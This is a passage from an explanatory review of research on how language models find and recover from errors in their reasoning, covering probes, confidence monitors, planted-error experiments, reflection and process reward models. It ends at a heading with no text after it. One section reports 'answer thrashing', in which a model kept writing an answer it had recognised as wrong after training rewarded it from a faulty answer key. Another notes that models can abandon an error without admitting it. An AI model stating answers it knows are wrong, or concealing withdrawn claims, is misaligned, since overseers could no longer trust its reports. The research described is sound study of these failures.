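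Two of the three models made fewer corrections with the hints. This seems to contradict Tyen and colleagues, but Li's hints were the models' own guesses about where the error was, and a wrong guess can direct attention away from the real error. Li writes that the hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek-Chat's corrections rose from 5 to 8.

### Separating the steps

Errors may be hard to find partly because ordinary written reasoning has no clear boundaries between steps. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models (3 to 120 billion parameters) write one complete thought at a time. If the answer was wrong, the model had to give the number of the first faulty thought. The software deleted that thought and everything after it, and the model continued from there. The researchers call this method Thought-ICS. For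 comparison, the same models also wrote ordinary chains of thought and quoted the passage they believed was wrong.

When the reasoning was written as separate thoughts, the text left after the cut was free of errors in 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% to 45% for ordinary text. Restarting from error-free text made a correct answer two to four times as likely. A model could always get error-free text by marking its first thought as wrong, but the larger models' choices clustered around the reference location.

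That reference came from three other language models, and all three agreed only 51% of the time. When they disagreed, Samanta and colleagues used the earliest step that any of them named. The difference between the two formats is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

These results apply to solutions already known to be wrong. When the models had to judge whether a solution was wrong themselves, they flagged 68% of wrong answers but also 33% of right ones. Over repeated rounds, the method then made 10.9% of initially right answers wrong and fixed 6.2% of initially wrong ones. Flagging an answer only when all nine checks rejected it prevented many false alarms, but it caught just 35% of wrong answers and still did more harm than good.

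The method became useful without outside help only when the researchers added a safeguard that returned to the original answer unless the model had accepted a corrected one. The models still had the weakness that Huang and colleagues found in 2023. They were fairly good at finding an error once they knew it existed, but much less reliable at deciding whether there was one.

### Doubt while writing

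All of these checks happen after the model has finished a solution, but it would be better to notice an error as soon as it appears, before later steps depend on it. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, asked four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters to state their confidence after every step. The study covered 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems and focused on 2,017 faulty solutions to problems that the model sometimes got right. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first errors, having picked the exact step in 85 of 100 solutions with known errors.

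The models' average confidence in the first wrong step was between 95.3% and 99.9%. A common measure of whether such confidence scores are informative is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step receives lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, the four models had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.56.

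Theron then replaced the confidence each model stated after the wrong step with either 95% or 10%, and the model continued from there. All four models gave more right answers with 10% than with 95%. The gain ranged from 3.7 percentage points in Mistral-7B to 22.5 in Phi-4, which rose from 2.0% to 24.5% correct. The models could therefore use a low confidence score to recover, but they rarely gave one themselves after a wrong step.

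Inserting doubt after a correct step did harm. Llama-3.1-8B then reached the right answer 68.8% of the time, down from 81.8%. Suppose a monitor inserts the 10% whenever it suspects an error, and a share π of its warnings are justified. If a justified warning gains g points and a false one costs h, the monitor helps on average when

π > h / (g + h)

For Llama-3.1-8B, g is 10.2 and h is 13.0, so at least 56% of the warnings have to be justified. The minimum for the other three models ranges from 36% to 67%. False alarms also accumulate over a chain. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of checking five correct steps without a false alarm.

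Theron tested only small models without reasoning training and cautions that the results may not carry over to reasoning models. Reasoning models write "Wait" or "let me check" without prompting, and von Recum and colleagues found that such expressions of doubt were important when models recovered from planted errors.

### A signal inside the network

A model might register a problem internally without writing anything about it. For each token, the network computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, to predict from these numbers whether a solution had reached a wrong answer:

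p(error) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state at the end of the solution, w and b are weights learned from solutions to 100 problems, and σ converts the result into a probability.

On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's own stated confidence. The model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. Across nine models with up to 72 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.98 in cross-validation on the training problems. Using only the first step, the probe reached 0.79 for Qwen2.5-3B, while a classifier that used only the words of that step reached 0.59.

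Yuan and colleagues call this hidden error awareness, but the name is too strong, because a signal at the first step can't detect an error the model hasn't made yet. The signal may partly reflect how hard the problem is. To check this, they compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe still gave wrong attempts higher error scores, averaging 0.48 against 0.28 for right ones. The gap was much smaller for Qwen2.5-14B. There was no clear gap for a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, though that comparison had only 14 problems.

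They conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. A diagnostic signal helps someone predict the outcome, while changing a causal one changes the outcome. A thermometer can show that a patient has a fever, but cooling the thermometer won't cure it. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the signal to improve results:

- They shifted the hidden states away from the direction that the probe associated with errors. Accuracy rose by at most 4 points, and the strongest shift cost Qwen2.5-3B 6 points.
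- They copied hidden states from a right attempt into a new one. With an equal mix of the two, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 65% to zero because its text became incoherent.
- They used the probe to choose the best of 12 attempts. Qwen2.5-3B scored 62%, well below the 75% from a simple majority vote.
- They had the model retry its answers. Retrying every answer cost 3 points, and retrying only the wrong ones gained 1.

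Only the first two results test causation directly, and neither is conclusive. An edit that ruins the text may be too crude to show what the signal does. In one variant of the copying experiment, subtracting the error direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 33% to 47%, though on few problems. The third result is stronger evidence against the probe itself, because choosing among attempts requires only that the probe diagnose errors well. It suggests that the probe is better at telling hard problems from easy ones than right attempts from wrong ones.

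Even a purely diagnostic signal could be enough to decide when to halt or escalate. Backtracking would also require locating the error, and Yuan and colleagues did not test whether the probe can do that.

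## How well do models recover from a wrong step?

Researchers usually study recovery by planting an error in a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. That way, they know where the error is and can compare the result with what the model does without it. Depending on the experiment's design, models recover nearly every time or hardly at all. Recovery from errors that models make on their own is harder to measure and appears to be less common.

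### One bad step in the model's own reasoning

Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took problems in mathematics, science and logic that all nine models had solved, and cut each model's reasoning 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. They then changed it in one of seven ways:

- They added a correct step written by another model, or paraphrased all the reasoning so far.
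- They scrambled the latest step with random characters, or replaced it with a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- They added a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, or replaced the latest step with the opening of some reasoning about an unrelated topic.

The model continued each changed version eight times, for about 2.9 million attempts in total. A problem counted as recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

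By this measure, most of the models recovered almost every time, whichever change the researchers made. The smallest, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, did worst, and changes near the beginning did more harm than later ones. In one example, the model had to find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is written in front of it. The researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9 into its reasoning. The model wrote that this was not quite right, went back to the wording of the problem and set up the correct equation.

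Most models also recovered from repeated errors. On the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with one paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. After five, QwQ-32B got 99.1% of its answers right, and seven of the other models scored between 85% and 99%. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 63% after one wrong step and 46% after five.

To see how models recovered, the researchers had a language model label whether each of the 20 sentences after a change expressed doubt about what came before. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences did. The share jumped immediately after a change, most of all after noise or misleading text, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in attempts that ended with the right answer.

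Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed many of the hesitations from the earlier text, and the model continued in the same assured style, with only 7.6% of its sentences expressing doubt. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though it kept the meaning. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is an important part of how models recover.

The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive, because paraphrasing changes the amount of doubt and also introduces wording unfamiliar to the model. A simple classifier could use the model's hidden states to tell paraphrased reasoning from the original with up to 99.6% accuracy. A more direct test added the word "Wait" after each change. After a wrong step, this improved recovery on the logic problems by less than one percentage point, though most models had little room to improve.

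After a wrong step, eight of the nine models also wrote 9% to 32% more text than in their original attempts. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much even after a correct step, so its figures are weak evidence about recovery. A Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the output more, by at least 53% in every model. Paraphrasing shortened the reasoning in seven of the nine models, by 22% to 62%.

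### Starting from somebody else's mistake

Other experiments gave much worse results. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) put the unwanted text at the start of the model's reasoning. The text was either empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered version of the right question, or an attempt at the right question with mistakes that led to a wrong answer.

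The researchers first asked models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to judge such texts without solving the problem. The larger models recognised irrelevant texts almost perfectly. But when the same texts appeared in their own reasoning, the models often carried on with them, and in the worst case accuracy fell by 92% of its original value. The models were poor at recognising texts with genuine mistakes even when they only had to judge them.

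Larger models sometimes recovered less well than smaller ones. When the opening was only the first tenth of an irrelevant text, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 failed responses from the 70-billion-parameter model. In 28 of them, the model had continued with the irrelevant topic. 29 of the 30 included at least one self-check, but only of details of the wrong problem.

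Instructing the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Ending the inserted text with "But wait, let me think again" helped more, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when the text was full-length and either contained mistakes or solved an altered question. Even so, the models reached at most about half the accuracy they had when they started from scratch.

Small models can also fail after a single wrong equation. *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a GSM8K word problem and asked them to finish it. When the last equation they were given was wrong, accuracy on 100 problems fell from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B, from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B, and from 98% to 73% for GPT-4o-mini. In one case, GPT-4o-mini received 42 + 14 = 54, halved the 54 as the next step required, and answered 27 instead of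 28.

Most of the larger models lost at most 7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost nothing. With so few problems, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the gap between the larger models and the smallest ones is far too large for that. When given 40 − 7 = 89, Gemini 3 Flash described the 89 as a typo and continued with 33.

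### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Von Recum and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the error | The model's own correct reasoning | None | The start of the dataset's solution |
| Wrong text | Usually one step | From a tenth of a train of thought to a complete attempt | One equation |
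| Position | 10% to 90% of the way through | The very start | A randomly chosen equation |
| Problems | Only those that all nine models had solved | For wrong attempts, only those a small model had sometimes failed | Random word problems |

Models probably recover much better when more sound reasoning comes before the error. A model that has already set up the problem correctly can compare a strange step with its earlier work, but if the strange text comes first, it can compare that text only with the question. In the *Fragile Thoughts* experiments, scattering irrelevant remarks through a correct solution lowered no model's score by more than 6 points. Irrelevant text seems to do the most harm when it replaces the line of reasoning entirely.

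The results of von Recum and colleagues point in the same direction as Yang's where the two designs are most alike. When they inserted the opening of an unrelated train of thought 10% of the way through the reasoning, adding "Wait" raised recovery on the logic problems by an average of 20.5 percentage points, so recovery without it must have been below 80%. When they made the insertion 90% of the way through, "Wait" added only 6.7 points.

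The choice of problems also contributes to the difference in results. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model could solve, including R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so that any failure would come from the change they had made. This tilted their set towards easy problems. Yang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation to write their wrong attempts, and had to drop any problem that it solved five times out of five, which tilted their set towards hard ones. Problem difficulty can't explain the failures of the smallest models in *Fragile Thoughts*, though, because Gemma 3 4B finished 95% of the same problems correctly when the equation was right.

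In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters which model wrote the reasoning. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, a second model put an error into this opening, and the first model continued as if it had written the whole text. For comparison, the models also continued from openings that a different model had written, again with an error. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems each model got right, for five of the seven models.

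| Model | No error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

Authorship made a large difference only for QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. Silver and colleagues suggest that its self-checking depended on a familiar style of writing, so an opening in another style did not trigger it. This fits von Recum's experiment, in which paraphrasing did harm. The result is also compatible with the earlier finding that models more readily reject errors that seem to come from a user or a tool, because here both openings appeared as the model's own words.

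For the other models, overall ability mattered more than whether they had written the reasoning themselves. Von Recum and colleagues found the same when they had one reasoning model continue another's altered reasoning. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of problems when it took over from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. When R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B took over from QwQ-32B, it recovered on 67%, barely more than the 65% it managed with its own reasoning.

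Reasoning training also seems to help, since QwQ-32B-Preview did better than the similarly sized Gemma 2 27B when each model continued from its own openings. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no such training, still solved over 40% of the problems, sometimes by writing that the problem gave a different figure and recalculating.

### Planted errors may be the easy ones

A planted error is usually one the model would not have made, in a problem it can solve. Success at recovering from planted errors may therefore overstate how often models recover in practice.

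In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted an arithmetic error at the start of four models' reasoning. On GSM8K, the three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases, while the fourth, Qwen3-4B, did so in 43%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected it in 82% of cases.

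The three R1-trained models gave the right final answer in at least 55% of the GSM8K cases, even though their reasoning had ended at a wrong one. This was much rarer in ordinary runs, where the models had made the errors themselves. The published percentages imply that the models gave the right final answer in at most 11% of the ordinary GSM8K runs in which their reasoning ended at a wrong one.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, tested whether models could recover from errors they had made on their own. They took wrong solutions by two Qwen3 models without reasoning training, cut them at four points, and added a short phrase expressing doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?" This helped, but the models still reached the right answer in only about 15% of cases. Near the end of a solution, continuing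 without the added doubt almost never worked.

### What reflection changes in ordinary runs

Reasoning models often reach an answer, then re-derive it or try another method before committing to an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 attempts from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every place where an attempt stated a possible final answer. People checked a sample of 426 of these marks and accepted 94%.

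Kang and colleagues counted the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection. If a model works out that the shop takes £162, writes "let me check", and gets £162 again, that reflection confirms the answer. If the model had first reached £142 and then changed it to £162, the reflection would be corrective.

Over 90% of reflections confirmed the answer the model already had, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of all tokens, yet final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers. Models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, even though they made more errors on the hard ones.

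These figures understate how useful reflection is, because a right first answer leaves nothing to correct. Kang and colleagues also trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it produced a candidate answer. This saved 30% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. So 19.1% of the attempts were wrong when the detector stopped them, and letting the model continue would have corrected about a fifth of these, a net gain of 3.8 percentage points. Some of that loss may come from the detector stopping too soon, but correcting a fifth of the errors could be well worth the extra tokens on an important problem.

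Models' reluctance to change an answer may also help explain the results of Yang and colleagues. In their study, models continued from wrong attempts that already ended in a final answer, sometimes with a statement that the calculation could be trusted. Kang and colleagues found that models seldom change course once they have given an answer.

Training on reflections improved accuracy mostly by making the models' first answers better. Kang and colleagues took correct solutions that contained many candidate answers and cut them after the first candidate, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version, keeping the number of training tokens equal. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the longest version than on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for only 0.3.

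Training on more examples of successful correction didn't teach the models to correct themselves either. The researchers varied the share of training solutions that corrected a wrong answer from none to all. After training, the models followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one about 4% to 6% of the time, and this rate didn't trend upward as the share increased. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. Their first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, but the gain from reflection grew by 0.3 points or less.

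Kang and colleagues suggest that solutions with many reflections expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem. Another possibility is that the models learned to fix more errors before giving any answer. The method can't detect this because it starts counting only at the first candidate answer. If a model writes 12 × 8 = 86, corrects it on the next line and then reaches £162, the repair counts as part of a successful first try. However, the trained models did not use more tokens to reach their first answer, so there is no sign of extra checking at that stage.

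### Repairs before the first answer

Kim and colleagues looked for repairs anywhere in a solution. They had GPT-5 pick out attempts in which a model went wrong, corrected itself and reached the right answer. In six models without reasoning training, GPT-5 found between 10 and 44 such attempts per model, less than 1% of the total. In four reasoning models, it found between 622 and 755 per model. Some of these repairs came after a first answer, but given these counts, looking only at reflections after that point probably misses others.

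Most of the repairs followed a visible problem, such as a contradiction or a failed check. In the reasoning models, 22% to 35% of repairs began with doubt alone. GPT-5 graded 16% to 37% of these doubts as justified, depending on the model, so the doubts were usually about work that was already right. Kim and colleagues argue that such doubts are still useful because many wrong solutions never produce a contradiction to reveal the error.

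*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, again without planting errors. GPT-4o labelled more than 15,000 solutions for faults and for habits such as self-correction. The researchers define the recovery rate as the share of solutions with at least one fault that still reach the right answer. On MATH-500, this rate was 41% for reasoning models and 18% for ordinary ones. On a test of logical reading, the ordinary models recovered more often, at 25% compared with 11%.

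The rate counts every lucky guess, meaning a right answer from wrong reasoning, as a recovery along with actual repairs, because lucky guesses are among the listed faults. GPT-4o could also see the correct answer, which may have affected how readily it found fault with a solution.

Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B attempt each of 250 problems eight times and compared attempts at the same problem, so differences in problem difficulty could not explain the results. With thinking turned on, attempts that included a self-correction were 27 points more accurate than those without. Attempts that expressed uncertainty differed in accuracy by less than one point from those that didn't. This doesn't prove that self-correction caused the higher accuracy, but it suggests that correcting a step matters more than expressing doubt about it.

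Kang and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the two 2026 studies used small or older open models. The strongest current models may benefit more from reflection, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to them.

### When the model has the right answer but writes the wrong one

Models occasionally detect an error and work out the correction but still write the wrong answer. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (its published report on the model's testing) describes a behaviour it calls answer thrashing. During training, the model sometimes switched back and forth between two answers and kept writing one it had recognised as wrong.

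In the published example, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It correctly derived 24 several times, but wrote 48 each time it stated the answer. It identified the error, gave the answer as 24, and then wrote 48 again. Its final response showed the calculation that gives 24 but had 48 in the answer box.

The answer key used in training was wrong, so the model had received higher rewards for 48. Anthropic traced the 48 to a feature, a pattern of activity inside the network, that is associated with saying "48" and was already active while the model processed the question. The model had apparently memorised the wrong answer, which competed with its correct calculation. A restart would probably not have helped much, because the question itself activated the memorised answer.

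Anthropic did not see this behaviour in ordinary trial use of Opus 4.6. In the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. It also found cases without a wrong answer key, including some where the model kept writing the wrong variable name in code. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour more broadly to memorised sequences. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right output, but it sometimes stopped and returned an empty answer.

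## How should training treat the steps after an error?

During training, models learn much of how they handle errors. A scoring rule determines which text they become more likely to produce. A solution without errors is easy to score. When a solution contains a false step, the rule must also score the steps after it, which may build on the error, correct it or be unrelated to it.

### Scoring answers and scoring steps

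Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, while process supervision scores individual steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two on GSM8K using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. They counted wrong answers and also had people check the reasoning behind right ones. Their trace error rate is the share of right answers reached through at least one wrong step.

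One version of the model learned to imitate solutions written by people, a form of process supervision because the training text contains every step. Another version learned from its own attempts, but only those that reached the right answer. The two versions gave wrong final answers about equally often, 22.3% and 23.5% of the time, but the trace error rate was 11.4% for the first and 19.8% for the second. The trace error rates are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. Counting only errors that both annotators saw gives 4.8% and 7.9%.

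Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score solutions written by another model. An outcome-supervised reward model learns from solutions in which every step has the same label, based on whether the final answer was right. A process reward model learns from step labels based on whether the steps so far are correct. When either kind helped choose among 96 attempts by the imitating model, the trace error rate fell to about 4%. Surprisingly, the outcome-supervised model's scores matched people's step labels more closely than the answer labels it was trained on, though the researchers warn that this may be specific to the dataset.

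To get the step labels, annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, which was either false information or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The researchers then labelled every step before the mistake as correct and every step from there on as incorrect, even if the model later undid the mistake.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Their labellers produced about 800,000 labels marking steps as positive, negative or neutral. The process reward model picked a correct solution from many attempts for 78% of the test problems. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this was about 8% better than outcome supervision. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the outcome-supervised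 model had a different and much larger training set. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* cautions that nobody knew how far the result would generalise beyond mathematics.

Lightman's labellers labelled steps only up to the first error. This kept the work on wrong solutions manageable and made it easier to compare process supervision, which uses labels on individual steps, with outcome supervision, which uses only the final result. Both methods normally give the same information about a right solution, and step labels add only the location of the first error in a wrong one. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that labelling later steps would have given process supervision an even greater advantage.

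Another reason for stopping is conceptual. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that later steps inherit the error, so whether each one is correct is no longer well defined. In the pen problem, for example, a labeller could mark 86 − 15 = 71 as correct because the subtraction is right, or as incorrect because the count is wrong.

### From step scores to a solution score

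To choose between whole solutions, the software has to combine the step scores into one number. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies them:

score = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T

Here rₜ is the estimated probability that step t contains no error, and T is the number of steps. The other common choice is the lowest step score, on the assumption that a chain of reasoning is only as reliable as its least reliable step.

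The product and the minimum of the step scores can rank solutions differently. Three steps at 0.9 each have a product of 0.73, while twenty steps at 0.98 each have a product of 0.67. The short solution therefore has the higher product, even though its minimum is lower.

Scoring a solution by the minimum or product of its step scores penalizes an error heavily even if the model corrects it. Suppose a model makes an error in the first of four steps, corrects it in the second and finishes properly, and the steps score 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. The minimum is 0.05 and the product is 0.04, so either rule would probably reject the solution even though its answer is right. Using the last step's score avoids this, but only if the reward model's scores can rise again after an error.

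### Labels from sampled continuations

Having people label each step is expensive, so many researchers estimate the labels from final answers. *LeanPRM* (2026) traces this approach to Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023. Software cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and checks the answers. In the simplest version, the step counts as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer.

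This measures whether the model can still succeed from that point, which is different from whether the step is true. If a model recovers from a certain false step with probability q, the chance that at least one of k continuations succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If the model has a 30% chance of recovering on each attempt (q = 0.3) and makes eight attempts (k = 8), the false step gets the label "correct" 94% of the time. The better a model is at recovering, the less useful these labels are for finding its mistakes. On a hard problem, a true step can get the label "incorrect" because the model never finishes the solution.

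The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two models label the same 1,000 solutions this way. The labels matched for only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer. Labelling about a million steps with one model took roughly 23,000 GPU hours.

### Finding the first error in ProcessBench

The standard test for process reward models is ProcessBench, which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It contains about 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school questions to olympiad problems, and people have marked the first error in each. A model has to pick that step, or report that the solution has no error. Its score is the harmonic mean

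F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is its accuracy on solutions with an error and b its accuracy on solutions without one. The harmonic mean punishes a model that does well on only one kind. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, for example, accepted all the correct grade-school solutions but located only 15.5% of the errors, for an F1 of 26.8.

Process reward models did poorly in the first tests. According to the summary in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), most failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, averaged about 88 in those tests. The table shows Jia and colleagues' results for much smaller models.

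| Reward model | Training labels | Grade-school problems | Hardest problems | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Sampled continuations | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on Math-Shepherd data | Sampled continuations | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with Jia's method | Final answers only | 65.7 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, with Jia's method | One human-derived label per solution | 78.1 | 52.8 | 64.3 |

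On the hardest problems, the second model accepted 95% of correct solutions but found only 4% of the errors. Labels that mark recoverable mistakes as correct would be expected to produce this pattern, but difficult problems could produce it too. The last row suggests that reliable labels help a lot, but the model in that row also started from a newer base.

ProcessBench keeps the rule of ignoring every step after the first error, so a reward model could misjudge every correction in the test and still get a perfect score.

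### When the solution recovers

Yang, He and colleagues tested the effect of this omission. They collected two sets of solutions that all reached the right answer, one with every step correct and one in which the model made an error and then corrected it. Three open process reward models judged whether each solution was right.

| Reward model | Accuracy with no errors | Accuracy with a corrected error |
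|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The last model rejected nearly three-quarters of the solutions that had recovered from an error. A system that used this model to choose among attempts would often discard a right answer because the attempt showed a correction.

To label the steps after an error, Yang and colleagues proposed two rules. Under error propagation, a step is incorrect if it builds on an earlier error without correcting it or trying something new. Under error cessation, a step is correct if it fixes the earlier mistake or starts a new approach that contains no error. Applied to a pen solution that recovers, these rules give different labels from the older methods:

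| Step | First-error rule | Sampled continuations, if the model usually recovers | Propagation and cessation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 86 | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |
| 86 − 15 = 71 | Incorrect, or no label | Correct | Incorrect |
| "Wait, 12 × 8 is 96." | Incorrect, or no label | Correct | Correct |
| 96 − 15 = 81 | Incorrect, or no label | Correct | Correct |
| 81 × £2 = £162 | Incorrect, or no label | Correct | Correct |

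The new rules also cover incomplete repairs. If the model changes 86 to 96 but continues with 71 pens, the correction counts as right and the next step as wrong. A model that recovers silently by writing 71 × £2 = £162 gets no credit for that last step, because it neither fixes the error nor starts again. However, a model can earn a "correct" label by moving to a new approach without admitting the error in the old one. That is reasonable for training a solver, but less helpful to an overseer who wants to know which claims the model has withdrawn.

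Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to apply the rules. People who checked the labels accepted 96% of them, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on 1.7 million of the o1 labels then chose among 64 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems. Its choices were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best of five other reward models. The new model also labelled individual steps more accurately, with an F1 of 0.83 against 0.77.

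Most of this gain may come from other differences in the reward models' training data rather than from the labels after the error. In a closer comparison, Yang and colleagues trained on the same solutions but cut each one at its first error. Accuracy on the MATH problems was then 78.0%, against 79.2% with the later steps included. When they added more solutions to make up for the discarded labels, the first-error version also reached 79.2%. On AIME 2024, a harder competition with 30 problems, seven were solved with the full labels and five with the enlarged first-error set. Labels after an error are therefore a good way to get more training data from each solution, but the evidence that they teach something special about recovery is weak.

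### Letting an error be removed

The method that Jia and colleagues tested assumes that a solution is right only if every step is right. It learns step scores from one label per solution, which requires working out which step made the solution wrong. Using the highest error score in the solution as its overall score failed because the last step comes after every earlier error. The reward model learned to detect errors only at that step and gave every other step a score near zero. Jia and colleagues replaced the maximum with a weighted average that favours high error scores but gives every step some weight.

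For reasoning in which the model corrects itself, one proposal is to represent the current state as a graph. Each premise or result is a node, and an arrow runs from each node to the results derived from it. The graph contains an error if any node is false or any result does not follow from the nodes it was derived from. Unlike a list of steps, the graph can lose nodes when the model withdraws a claim.

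In the pen problem, the first attempt calculates 86, then 71, then £142. A full correction replaces all three with 96, 81 and £162, leaving a graph with no errors. If the model replaces only the 86, the graph still contains an error because 71 doesn't follow from 96. The reward model can score the graph before and after each step, and if the estimated error probability falls, the step helped.

This distinguishes correcting a number from correcting everything that used it. But Jia and colleagues proposed it as a conceptual extension and did not test it. It also requires a way to turn the text into a graph and identify which claims the model has withdrawn. Models often leave this unclear, for example by writing "let me try another way" when they may still be using the earlier result.

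Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, tested a simpler way to let a score recover. Their reward model estimates two probabilities for each step: α, that the step breaks a valid line of reasoning, and β, that it repairs an invalid one. If gₜ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)βₜ

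Before the first step, g is 1. If the reward model assigns the 86 a break probability of 0.9, g falls to 0.1. The subtraction barely changes g. If the correction then has a repair probability of 0.9 and a break probability of 0.05, g rises to about 0.91. This calculation has the same form as Miranda's on-track and off-track model, but its probabilities depend on what each step contains.

Setting β to zero brings back the old rule that an invalid solution stays invalid. This lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the reward model guided a search through possible steps, but by only 0.8 points when it chose among finished solutions. The larger drop during search makes sense because a search using the old rule can abandon a solution just before it recovers.

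The scores also helped in reinforcement learning. A common method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more probable. If every attempt fails, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing. Gan and colleagues used step scores only in those cases. Average accuracy on six tests was 63.0% with GRPO alone and 65.4% with their step scores added. Without the repair probability it was 63.2%, so nearly all the benefit disappeared. Using an ordinary process reward model trained on part of Lightman's data lowered accuracy slightly, from 59.2% before any reinforcement learning to 59.0%.

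Lightman's labels end at the first error, so Gan and colleagues had little direct evidence of repairs to train on. Their reward model learned about recovery mostly from whether whole solutions succeeded.

### Teaching a model to recover

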